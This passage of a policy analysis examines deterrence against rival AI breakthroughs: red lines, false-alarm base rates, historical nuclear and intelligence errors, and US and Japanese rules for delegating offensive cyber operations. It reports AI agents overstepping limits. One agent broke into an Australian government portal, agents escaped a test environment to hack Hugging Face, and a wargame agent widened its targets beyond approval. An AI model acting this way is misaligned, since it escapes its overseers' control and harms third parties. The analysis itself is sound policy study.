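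The comparison with tax law is a good answer to salami slicing. A rival that doesn't know where the danger begins has reason to keep well back, instead of stopping just below the threshold as taxpayers do when they know exactly where it is.

But their best example of successful ambiguity, the American threat to answer cyberattacks with nuclear weapons, leaves the threshold vague, while everyone would notice if the power grid failed. In a similar case from Abecassis, the United States leaves open how it would respond to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, but nobody would have trouble recognizing the invasion. With automated research, by contrast, the two governments could disagree about whether the event had happened at all. A rival might sincerely believe it was still far from the line when the sabotage began, and would then see it as an unprovoked attack.

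Vague terms also work in law because a judge hears both sides and applies the terms to the facts of each case, and a higher court can correct the result. A head of government can use similar judgment in a crisis. A leader who had warned a rival against "excessive" automation could consider how good the intelligence was, whether talks were making progress and what the rival seemed to intend, and then decide not to respond to a doubtful case.

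If a red line is vague, a commander with pre-delegated authority has to make the leader's decision about whether it has been crossed. Told to disrupt a project that is "close to dominance," one commander might act on OpenAI's 46% while another waited for full automation, and both could claim to have followed the order. Software with an automatic trigger can't exercise judgement, so whoever writes the rule has to replace "excessive" with a number or a defined event.

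Setting that number brings back the problems of a precise line. If the order takes effect when AI completes half of a laboratory's research tasks, the rival can hold the recorded share at 49%, or pass 50% while people still make every important decision. A government might try to get the advantages of both vague and precise lines by announcing a vague one publicly and secretly giving the commander a precise one. The rival could then cross the secret line without knowing it, during talks meant to clarify the public one.

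## How often would a state wrongly conclude that a rival had broken through?

Wherever a government draws its red line, somebody has to report that the rival has crossed it, and the report may be wrong. Nobody can measure how often that would happen, because no intelligence service has a record of AI breakthroughs it caught or missed. But if breakthroughs are rare, most alarms could be false even when the intelligence is good.

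### What another state could see

A foreign intelligence service would have to infer a breakthrough from indirect signs. Each sign has ordinary explanations, and a real breakthrough might not produce it. The entries below are illustrations.

| Indicator | What might cause alarm | Ordinary explanation | How a real breakthrough could escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | A company suddenly buys far more advanced chips | It is expanding a cloud service or buying before export controls tighten | Better methods let researchers do more with the chips they have |
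| Power use | A data centre's consumption jumps and stays high | It has more customers | The company moves chips from customers to research, and total consumption hardly changes |
| Staff movements | Leading researchers stop publishing and move to a guarded site | The company is protecting trade secrets | AI systems take over the work while the researchers keep their jobs |
| Stolen communications | An executive writes that the models now improve themselves | The executive is boasting, or someone planted the message | The few people who know avoid writing it down |
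| Published results | A model does much better than anyone expected | The developer prepared it for that particular test | The developer keeps its best model to itself |

In his AI Frontiers critique of MAIM, Jason Ross Arnold focuses on how such signs can differ from actual progress. The MAIM proposal emphasizes computing power, chips and data centres, but Arnold thinks new algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data could matter just as much, and satellites cannot photograph them.

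Arnold gives an example of each kind of mistake. In the false alarm, American analysts see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, but China is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Officials in Washington then activate their sabotage plans, "unless they're already automatically activated". In the missed breakthrough, American spies fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory has adopted a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence first.

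Progress may also come in bursts too quick for spies or inspectors to follow. At least a dozen American laboratories work on leading models, some at several sites, so a rival has many places to watch. Spying that tracks progress can also be used to steal methods, which gives the state being watched good reason to stop it. Arnold expects China to track American progress more easily than the United States tracks China's, because security at American laboratories is lax. Leading Chinese companies reveal much by releasing their models openly, but their laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate. If so, the United States is more likely to misjudge China's progress than China is to misjudge American progress.

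Delaney is less worried about missed breakthroughs, because AI has improved fairly steadily and a sudden jump from one new algorithm would be surprising. This is reasonable, but it does little to address false alarms, since the longer a government watches, the more innocent events will look alarming.

### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose a rival has a 0.5% chance of making a breakthrough in any month. An intelligence service detects 90% of breakthroughs, and in a month without one it has a 2% chance of wrongly reporting one. These numbers are invented, but a service that performed this well would be impressive.

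Over 10,000 such months, there would be 50 real breakthroughs, and the service would detect 45 of them. It would also raise 199 false alarms in the other 9,950 months, so only 45 of its 244 alarms, or about 18%, would be correct. A false alarm would occur about once every four years, and the chance of at least one in a decade would be 91%. A commander ordered to sabotage the rival's project at every alarm would launch more than four mistaken attacks for each one that followed a real breakthrough.

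In general, if *p* is the monthly chance of a breakthrough, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Better detection hardly helps, because nearly all the errors come from the many months without a breakthrough. Even if a service caught every breakthrough, only 20% of its alarms would be right. Halving the false-alarm rate instead would raise the share to 31%.

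A government could instead wait until two indicators, such as an intercepted message and a change in how a data centre operates, both pointed to a breakthrough. If each performs as above and their errors are independent, both would give a false alarm in the same month only 0.04% of the time, or about once in 200 years. About 91% of alarms would then be correct. But the government would miss 19% of real breakthroughs instead of 10%, because it would respond only to those that both indicators detected.

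The government may still detect a missed breakthrough later. If it had an independent 81% chance of detection each month, it would catch 96% of breakthroughs within two months. But a rival that had found a good way to hide its work would probably keep using it, so a second month of monitoring would add little to the chance of detection.

A government that feared missing a breakthrough above all could act when either indicator went off. It would catch 99% of real cases, but only 11% of its alarms would be right. Arnold explains that leaders might prefer this approach because they could see a missed breakthrough as the end of their country's independence, and the consequences of a mistaken attack as survivable.

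The answer also depends on *p*, which nobody knows. If *p* were 0.1% a month, an alarm from one indicator would be right 4% of the time and an alarm from two would be right 67% of the time. At 2% a month, the figures would be 48% and 98%. Two leaders could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to believe the same report if they already had different views of how close the rival was.

### When two sources are really one

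The earlier example of pre-delegation required two intelligence agencies to agree, which helps only if one can be wrong when the other is right. Suppose each still raises a false alarm in 2% of quiet months, but half of those alarms have a common cause, such as a forged document that both have read. Both would then be wrong together in about 1% of months, roughly 25 times as often as if their errors were independent.

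| Evidence required | Alarms that are right | Real breakthroughs missed | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 18% | 10% | 4 years |
| Two, fully independent | 91% | 19% | About 200 years |
| Two, a tenth of false alarms shared | 64% | 19% | 36 years |
| Two, half of false alarms shared | 29% | 19% | 8 years |
| Two, all false alarms shared | 17% | 19% | 4 years |

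The table assumes that the two agencies detect real breakthroughs independently. In the bottom row, the second agency filters out no false alarms but causes the government to miss some real breakthroughs, so the government would do better with one agency. Even a small overlap in the agencies' errors greatly increases the rate of false alarms, because fully independent errors rarely coincide. An order that requires two agencies to agree must therefore also require them to obtain their evidence separately, and someone has to check that they did, which can be difficult when agencies conceal their sources from each other.

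### Nuclear warnings in 1979, 1980 and 1983

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air-defence command, showed hundreds of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Alarms also sounded at several other military sites (UPI, 2019). Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the attack did not look like a local fault because it appeared in more than one place. But according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, a technician had put a training tape into a computer, which sent the same simulated attack to all the main warning centres. The Pentagon's investigator was never able to reproduce the fault.

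Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert and that an emergency command plane took off. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that officers stood the forces down because the warning satellites and radars had detected nothing unusual. The training tape had affected the screens in the different command centres but not these sensors.

The following year, one faulty component in NORAD's computers caused three false warnings in ten days. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described them to President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and operators immediately recognized it as false. The second, on 3 June, lasted about half an hour. National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was woken with a report of 2,200 Soviet missiles, but learned that it was false before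 he called the president. The missile counts had jumped abruptly and differed between command centres, and again the sensors had detected no attack.

Engineers then changed the computer program to recognize the error if it recurred. When it did recur, on 6 June, the new program did not immediately identify it. Brown warned Carter to expect more false alerts, but trusted "human safeguards" to prevent a crisis. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, concluded in 1981 that later changes should prevent a repeat of either year's failures. Like many repairs, those changes dealt only with errors that engineers had already seen.

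In March 1980, American officers also faced a warning caused by real missiles. The Soviet Union launched several near the Kuril Islands, and the projected path of one covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. NORAD called a conference to assess the threat and ended it five minutes later, once it was clear that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. The sensors had worked, but the early data fitted both a test and an attack. Intelligence about a rival's AI would more often be ambiguous in this way, since the chips and the researchers would be real and only their purpose would be in doubt.

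The Soviet Union had its own false warning on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported first one and then four more American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had minutes to decide, and ground radar could not yet confirm or rule out the launches. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, because he reasoned that the United States would not start a war with five missiles and he did not fully trust the new system. He later admitted he had not been sure. Investigators blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds.

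In each case, people checked the warning against something outside the system that had produced it. In 1979 and 1980 they had other sensors, and in 1983 Petrov had little more than an idea of what a real attack would look like. An official who received a warning about a rival's AI would be closer to Petrov's position, but would have no past breakthroughs to compare the warning with. Waiting about half an hour would also show whether a nuclear alarm was false, because the missiles would either land or fail to appear. A false alarm about AI might never be ruled out so clearly, because a laboratory that had not achieved intelligence recursion would look much like one that was hiding it.

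### Iraq's weapons

Some false alarms survive months of checking. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq the following month and searched until March 2003 without finding any stockpiles. The United States and its allies invaded anyway. Investigators later found that Iraq had no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

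Shared sources were part of the problem. Much of the case for mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. His claims circulated widely, but no one in Washington had tested them because German intelligence, which handled him, did not let American officers question him directly. He later admitted making them up.

The analysts were also determined not to underestimate Iraq's nuclear programme again, because they had discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that it was much further along than they had believed. When they found little evidence of weapons, they took this as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding them. Saddam Hussein made matters worse, because he wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons.

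The agencies had five months between the estimate and the invasion, and inspectors were in the country for most of that time. Faster checking would not have helped, because the analysts would have interpreted the new evidence in the same way. They needed to decide beforehand what they would expect to see if they were wrong, and to treat the inspectors' failure to find weapons as evidence against their conclusion. Analysts who were convinced that a rival was close to intelligence recursion could make the same mistake, interpreting a rise in its chip purchases as preparation and the lack of a rise as concealment.

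The case also weakens an argument for building a delay into an automatic trigger. A delay of an hour or a month might give officials time to find a faulty chip or a misread satellite image, but it gives little protection against a false belief that the whole government shares.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best comparable model at the time. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips.

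According to a passage from *The Cipher Brief* that AI Frontiers quotes, senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised", and the intelligence agencies had apparently not done enough research to warn them. DeepSeek credited better algorithms for much of its success, which supports Arnold's point about chips and data centres.

The surprise over R1 was strange, because DeepSeek had published a detailed paper on the underlying model in December. The paper put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million and said that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Many people still compared that figure with the entire budgets of American laboratories and thought that China had made leading AI almost free. Policymakers first overlooked DeepSeek's progress, and then the public exaggerated it. R1 was an important model, but it did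 not give China a large and lasting advantage.

Outsiders could correct the exaggeration because DeepSeek had released the model for anyone to download and test. If American spies had stolen a memo about a secret model with the same scores and the same $5.6 million figure, they could not easily have found out what the figure left out.

### Reasons to hide progress or exaggerate it

Under MAIM, a state whose project is ahead has reason to hide its lead, since rivals threaten to sabotage the project. Arnold expects such a state to combine secrecy with false information suggesting that it is behind, perhaps using AI to make the deception more convincing. If concealment cut the share of breakthroughs that the service detects in the earlier illustration from 90% to 50%, only 11% of its alarms would be correct.

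Companies often have an incentive to exaggerate their progress, because investors and customers prefer a company that seems about to succeed. A founder who predicts superintelligence within two years may be raising money. A weaker state might also exaggerate its progress to win concessions or discourage an attack, much as Saddam Hussein did to deter Iran. In an AI race, such a bluff could instead provoke a rival to sabotage the state's AI projects.

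Intelligence agencies have an incentive to warn too often, because an agency will face an inquiry if it misses a breakthrough but can defend false alarms as caution. After an embarrassment like DeepSeek, analysts may warn about the next model on weaker evidence.

### A company's AI hacks a government

A government could also mistake a company's malfunctioning AI for an attack by another state. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching Australian spending on medicine when it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed its files and created a small test file. According to OpenAI, the agent found no patient records. An investigator who found those traces could easily have suspected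 a foreign intelligence service of testing its access before a larger operation.

The Australian government did not notice the break-in until OpenAI told it. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not write to the government until 10 September, almost 12 weeks after the break-in. The email went to a public inbox. Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) reports that, according to the minister responsible, someone checked the inbox once a day and many of the messages were hoaxes. Technical staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived.

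Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 23 September. He said, "This is a new world that we are dealing with" (ABC News, *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says*, 2026). OpenAI later apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). In early October, it disclosed that a model had also obtained unpublished fire statistics from a New South Wales agency (ABC News, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026).

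Nobody in Canberra blamed another state, so the incident shows only that the conditions for such a mistake exist. An earlier incident came closer to one, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site AI developers use to store and share code. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. For a time, investigators were therefore dealing with an attack that OpenAI did not know its agents had carried out.

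If the target had been a Chinese AI laboratory while both governments were threatening to sabotage each other's projects, China could have taken the intrusion for the first step in an American escalation. The White House would have truthfully denied this, but might not have known enough to explain what had happened. In *US v China* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, Cory Alpert points out that the Australian news broke while President Xi Jinping was visiting Washington. He argues that the incident raised the prospect of hostile actions "without a political decision behind them". Strategists usually ask what a rival's government intended by an attack, but the US government would not have intended this one.

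Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet then reviewed the response. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found that the government had good procedures for malicious hacking, but had not designed them to recognize a new kind of incident like this one. It recommended that the government consider requiring AI companies to report such incidents within a fixed time. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), but accepting them did not itself create a duty to report. Prompt reporting would help prevent false alarms, because a company that quickly admits responsibility clears its government of suspicion. It would help less between rivals, since China might not believe an American company's admission.

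### The strike on Minab

A government that is right about a rival's project can still be wrong about a particular building. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI targeting system made by Palantir, helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

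The cause is still disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). If the reports of outdated intelligence are correct, the software could have worked as intended and still helped select the wrong target.

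Plans to disrupt a rival's AI project would face the same danger. Officials might choose the targets months or years before an alarm, and companies can move their work between data centres far more easily than an army can move a base. By the time a commander acted, a listed data centre might be storing a hospital's records while the research continued elsewhere. Pre-delegation would make such a mistake more likely if it let the commander act at once without checking the target again.

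## What do pre-approved cyber operations show about delegating offensive action?

The United States lets its defense secretary approve some attacks on foreign computers without asking the president each time. No government has published an order to disrupt a rival's AI project, so these rules are probably the closest existing example of what one would look like.

### Who approves an American cyber operation?

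President Obama issued the *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, known as Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), in October 2012, and Edward Snowden leaked it the following year. It separated spying on foreign networks from operations meant to disrupt or damage them. The president had to approve any operation that was reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", meaning loss of life, serious damage to property, retaliation against the United States, serious harm to foreign policy or serious economic impact.

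An agency planning an attack had to coordinate it with other departments, including State, Justice and Homeland Security. Policy disputes could go up through committees of deputies and department heads. Officials had to weigh the risk of retaliation, the intelligence they might lose, who owned the target network and whether the attack would set an unwelcome precedent. They also needed the consent of any country where they expected the attack to have effects, unless the United States was defending itself or the president had approved a military action or made an exception.

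PPD-20 did pre-delegate one kind of action. The defense secretary could order an "Emergency Cyber Action" if an imminent threat or ongoing attack left no time to reach the president. The action had to be necessary to prevent imminent loss of life or damage of lasting national importance. It also had to be nonlethal, no larger or longer than necessary, and unlikely to have significant consequences, so the secretary still could not order the kind of attack that most needed the president's approval.

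Critics thought the process was far too slow. John Bolton, who became national security adviser in 2018, described approvals as "frozen solid" when he arrived. That August, President Trump replaced PPD-20 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which let the president delegate "well-defined authorities" for time-sensitive operations to the defense secretary. *The Pentagon's General Counsel on the Law of Military Operations in Cyberspace* (Chesney, 2020) explains that the delegation covers actions below the use of force, or below a level that would cause death, destruction or significant economic impacts. The rest of the memorandum is classified, including how urgent an operation must be to count as time-sensitive.

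The State Department spent years trying to win back some influence. CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon* describes a revision that reached President Biden in November 2022. Under it, the Pentagon kept most of its powers but had to send the White House its plans well before an operation, and other agencies gained a formal way to dispute those plans.

The second Trump administration planned to re-examine NSPM-13, according to Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*, but has apparently announced no result. In its March 2026 national cyber strategy, the administration promises to use "the full suite" of defensive and offensive operations. *Trump calls for more aggressive responses to cyberattacks in long-awaited cyber strategy* (2026) notes that the strategy does not directly mention China or Russia.

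In August 2026, Trump signed a memorandum that lets vetted American companies attack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. Stanciuc's *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations* (2026) reports that it excludes hackers directed by foreign states. The law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026) explains that officials must review every operation and approve it in writing, and that each company must post a $1 million bond. The two officials who run the programme cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force, according to Hunton's *White House Memorandum Establishes Framework for Government-Directed Private Sector Cyber Operations*. Presidents have thus delegated more cyber decisions since 2012, but have kept decisions about the most harmful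 operations for themselves.

### What did Congress authorize?

Congress also thought the government was too slow to respond. Section 1642 of the *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018) covers Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. It applies if one of them is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace against the American government or people, including attempts to influence elections, so a single intrusion would not be enough.

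The "National Command Authority" has to decide that such a campaign is under way. In *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations*, Chesney defines that authority as the president and the defense secretary, or their deputized alternates. They may then let the secretary order Cyber Command to act on foreign networks to stop the attacks or deter more, as long as the response is "appropriate and proportional". Section 1642 is therefore a standing authority, but it does not let a commander decide alone that a campaign has begun.

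The Senate's original version covered only Russia. The lawmakers who negotiated the final text added the other three states and complained that the administration's "passivity" would encourage more aggression. In December 2022 Biden signed another defense act, which included a similar provision covering campaigns by any "foreign power" (The Record's *Biden signs $858 billion defense policy bill into law*).

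Section 1632 of the 2019 act dealt with a different cause of delay, a years-long argument among officials over whether a secret military cyber operation was a covert action, which would require the president's written approval. Congress settled the matter by classing such operations as traditional military activity, as long as the president or the defense secretary authorizes them. The section names no states and does not require a hostile act. Its permitted purposes include anything done "as directed by the President or the Secretary," so Chesney thinks the list may have no practical effect. But the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* (2021) adds that the section does not authorize any specific operation.

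In return, Congress required reports:

- The defense secretary must notify the armed services committees within 48 hours of a military cyber operation meant to have effects abroad, outside places where American forces are already fighting.
- The secretary must brief the committees every quarter on recent cyber operations.
- In any year when Cyber Command acts under section 1642, the committees must also receive quarterly reports on those actions.
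- Once a year, the secretary must report on the four states' attacks to the armed services, intelligence and foreign affairs committees.
- Under a rule added in 2019, the secretary must tell the armed services committees within 15 days if the president delegates a cyber power that would normally stay at the top. Plans approved under that power require another notice, which must name the countries involved.

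Under the 2019 rule, if a president gave the defense secretary advance authority to disrupt a rival's AI laboratory by cyberattack, a few lawmakers would apparently have to learn of it within about two weeks, long before anyone used that authority. They could ask what evidence would trigger an attack and when the authority would expire, but the rule does not require their consent.

### Japan's independent check

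Japan passed laws in 2025 that let its police and armed forces break into foreign servers used for cyberattacks and disable them. The police must first consult the foreign minister. The prime minister can also call in the Self-Defense Forces if a sophisticated foreign attack hits the government or critical infrastructure, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House*. The same power covers attacks on the systems of the Self-Defense Forces and of American forces in Japan.

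Japan's rules differ from the American ones mainly in requiring an independent commission to approve these operations beforehand. Members of Congress usually hear about an American operation afterwards, and everyone who can stop one works for the president. In an emergency, however, Japanese officials can act first and notify the commission later. This exception is hard to avoid, because an attack on a power grid may cause damage before the commission can meet, but it removes the independent check when officials are most rushed.

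There is no record yet of how often they use the exception. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Japan's New Active Cyber Defense Law* expected the power to disable servers to take effect within a year and a half. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan's New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* gives 2027 as the year the law becomes operational.

### Did delegation make operations faster or better?

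The best-known operation under NSPM-13 took place around the November 2018 US elections. Cyber Command cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" that had spread propaganda during the 2016 election. It also sent messages to individual Russian hackers to show that it knew who they were.

Cyber Command has grown busier since then. Its acting commander reported more than 6,000 successful operations in 2024, up from 2023 (Defense Daily's *Cyber Command Increasing Operations, Acting Commander Says*). The total for 2025 was over 8,000, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). These totals are weak evidence of how common delegated attacks are, because much of the command's work is defensive. In "hunt forward" missions, for example, American teams search allied networks for intruders at the host's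 invitation. The command ran 38 of these between 2018 and late 2022, and more than two dozen in 2025, according to its chief, General Rudd.

Military leaders have also acknowledged cyber operations against Iranian nuclear facilities, in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in the 2026 war with Iran. But these operations supported military campaigns the president had ordered, so they are poor evidence of what happens when a president lets someone else decide.

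Officials say delegation saves time. In WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded 'operational success,' Federal CISO says*, a White House cybersecurity official called the new process much quicker. A source told CyberScoop that moving fast had brought Cyber Command "a bunch of good wins" against Russia in Ukraine, and that the Pentagon's supporters had cited them in arguing that it should keep its powers. Both claims are plausible, since a process with fewer objections should be faster. But nobody has published how long approvals took before and after 2018, and the people praising the change had an interest in defending it.

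Secrecy makes these claims almost impossible to check. The administration withheld NSPM-13 even from Congress for more than a year. One lawmaker who read it felt "more confident that the necessary checks are in place", according to MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long-Awaited Memorandum From White House on Cyber Policy*, but the public cannot make the same judgement. Officials are also more likely to reveal a success than an operation that failed, hit the wrong network or alarmed an ally, so the public record probably makes delegation look safer than it is.

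### Has persistent engagement caused escalation?

NSPM-13 supported a broader strategy that Cyber Command calls "persistent engagement". The command tries to be in constant contact with hackers, often inside their own systems, instead of waiting for them to reach American networks. General Paul Nakasone, who introduced the strategy in 2018, wanted to impose "tactical friction and strategic costs" on adversaries.

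A Chinese scholar and former army colonel called the strategy destabilizing, and some American observers feared that easier approval would lead to escalation. In 2018, the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Do the Trump Administration's Changes to PPD-20 Mean* argued that these fears might be overblown. The August 2026 memorandum revived them. *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reports warnings that private operations could cause escalation or lead victims to blame the wrong party.

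So far, the public record favours those who worry less about escalation. No acknowledged American cyber operation outside a war is known to have provoked a military attack. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, the White House reportedly considered missile strikes. Cyber Command disrupted Iranian systems instead, which may have prevented something worse. Chesney calls this a de-escalatory response.

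Even so, the lack of escalation is weak evidence about harsher attacks. NSPM-13 delegates only operations below a certain level of harm, so the delegated operations did not include those most likely to provoke retaliation. Rivals may also have retaliated secretly, in ways that only intelligence agencies could connect to an American attack.

The strategy hasn't stopped hostile hacking either. In April 2020, senators from both parties asked Nakasone to act against Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean hackers who were targeting pandemic research. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes how Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by China, gained lasting access to American energy, water and transport systems, apparently to disrupt them in a crisis. Nobody outside the two governments can say whether China did this partly in response to American operations or would have done it anyway, and the governments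 may not know either.

### Would the same rules work for a foreign AI project?

Most of these authorities answer a hostile act, whereas a rival's AI breakthrough might involve only lawful research by a private company.

| Authority | What must happen first | Limit on effects | Would a rival's AI breakthrough qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPD-20 emergency action (2012–2018) | An imminent threat or ongoing attack, with no time to reach the president | Nonlethal and unlikely to have significant consequences | Almost certainly not |
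| NSPM-13 | A time-sensitive need, which the public rules do not define | Below the use of force, or below death, destruction or significant economic impact | Perhaps, but only for mild disruption |
| Section 1642 | A sustained campaign of cyberattacks by one of four states | Proportional to those attacks | Only if the project supported the attacks |
| August 2026 memorandum | Cybercrime by a foreign criminal group | No likely death, serious injury or use of force without higher approval | No |
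| Japan's 2025 laws | A serious cyberattack or the threat of one | Disabling the servers involved | No |

Section 1642 is flexible enough that a president could argue Volt Typhoon already amounts to an ongoing Chinese campaign. But the response has to be aimed at "such attacks," so the president would have to connect the AI laboratory to the hacking. That might be easy if Chinese hackers were using the laboratory's models, but very hard if the laboratory were only training a better one. Whether other law would let the president order an attack anyway is a separate question.

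The limits on harm would be an even bigger obstacle. A disruption mild enough for the defense secretary to approve would probably be too mild to delay a rival much. Cutting off a troll farm around an election was useful because its propaganda would matter much less afterwards. A laboratory that lost a day could resume its research the next morning, and if it had been 18 months from superintelligence, the attack would have added only about 0.2% to that time. An attack that delayed the research by several months would probably cause serious economic harm and invite retaliation, and under PPD-20 the likelihood of either would have required the president to make the decision.

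A president could raise the limit for AI, but that would remove the feature that made delegation tolerable. The mostly quiet record since 2018 would then no longer be evidence that delegation was safe.

Leading AI projects also share infrastructure with civilian services. A company may train its models in the same data centres that run its public services, or rent computing power in a third country. PPD-20 required officials to make reasonable efforts to find out who owned a target and who else an attack might affect. Officials would have to repeat that research whenever the company moved its work.

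The closest precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software widely attributed to the United States and Israel that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Its makers aimed it only at that plant, but it had spread to computers in many countries by the time researchers discovered it in 2010. It did little harm to those computers because it was designed to act only on particular equipment. According to press accounts, Presidents Bush and Obama oversaw the campaign themselves rather than delegating it, even though the target was a single, mostly isolated plant.

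Delegation also works best for decisions that officials make often. Commanders get practice from thousands of missions a year, and they can learn from small mistakes where the rules are wrong. PPD-20 supported this learning by having officials record the reasons for each policy decision, to guide later proposals with similar risks. Nobody has acknowledged disrupting a foreign AI breakthrough, so a commander deciding whether to do it would have no known case to follow.

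### What changes when AI agents carry out the attack?

*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) gives three reasons why cyberattacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects: attackers struggle to predict what an attack will do, classification rules hinder them, and they have too few experts. Sulmeyer expects AI agents to help mainly by easing the shortage of experts.

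Even if AI made attacks much faster, removing human approval would shorten the response to a rival's breakthrough only slightly. In the earlier illustration, officials took nine weeks to detect and assess the breakthrough, five days to authorize an attack, and two weeks to carry it out. If AI agents cut the attack to one day, approval would take up five of the last six days instead of five of the last 19, and commanders would have a stronger case for delegation. But removing approval would shorten the resulting 69-day response by only 7%.

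Acting faster also does not make an attack's effects easier to predict, and every American limit on delegated attacks depends on someone forecasting the harm. If AI agents let a government attack many more systems without making the effects much easier to foresee, officials will approve larger operations based on equally doubtful forecasts.

An agent may also change its plan during the attack. In July 2026 the think tank CSIS ran an exercise in which members of two congressional committees played the United States and an AI agent played China during a crisis over Taiwan. The agent began by attacking West Coast ports. As the Americans changed their defences, it also attacked the software that shipping companies rely on, then turned to undefended AI tools for scheduling cargo. In a real operation, an official's approval to attack the ports would not have covered the later targets, and the official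 might not have learned of them until afterwards.

A government could require the agent to pause for approval before moving to a new target, but would lose some of the speed it wanted. The August 2026 memorandum keeps a person in charge of approving each operation, but it also requires the programme to use automation to streamline its work. If software prepares proposals faster than officials can read them, their approval could become a formality. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum on military AI issued in June 2026, holds commanders at every level personally accountable for following its rules (Small Wars Journal (2026)). The threat of punishment may make commanders more careful about starting an agent, but it would not stop one that was already running.

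PPD-20 warned that an attack could take considerable time and effort to prepare if the attacker did not already have access to the target. A government that wanted to strike quickly would therefore have to break into the rival's laboratory long before any breakthrough and keep its access secret. If the laboratory then developed much more capable AI, it could use that AI to search its own networks for intruders. The government might lose its access just when the conditions for using it were met, and the rival would have found evidence of a planned attack.

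## What law would allow an attack on a foreign AI project?

To delegate an attack on a rival's AI project, an American president would first need the legal power to order one. That power could come from the Constitution, the law on covert action or a vote of Congress. International law is much stricter, but the Trump administration holds that the UN Charter does not limit the president's power to use force under American law.

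### The president's own power

The Constitution lets Congress declare war and makes the president commander in chief, but does not specify how large an operation the president can order alone. Courts have mostly avoided the question, so in practice Justice Department lawyers answer it. Their test, applied in the Office of Legal Counsel's *April 2018 Airstrikes Against Syrian Chemical-Weapons Facilities* (2018), requires the president to reasonably believe that the operation serves an important national interest. The operation must also fall short of a war in the constitutional sense, usually a long and substantial conflict that puts American forces at serious risk.

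The lawyers were defending an attack with 105 missiles on three Syrian sites, including a research centre. Commanders wanted to damage Syria's ability to develop chemical weapons, much as an attack on an AI laboratory would aim to slow a rival's work. The legal website Just Security lists the national interests the lawyers accepted, including deterring the spread of chemical weapons. A president could probably describe a dangerous AI project in similar terms. But Syria had just killed dozens of people with chemical weapons, whereas the rival's laboratory might not have harmed anyone.

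Neither part of the test has restrained presidents much. Legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Curtis Bradley consider the national-interest part almost meaningless as a limit, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Flawed War Powers Report on Iran*. Goldsmith, who once led the Office of Legal Counsel, says in Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran* that he knows of no case in which the other part led lawyers to refuse a president.

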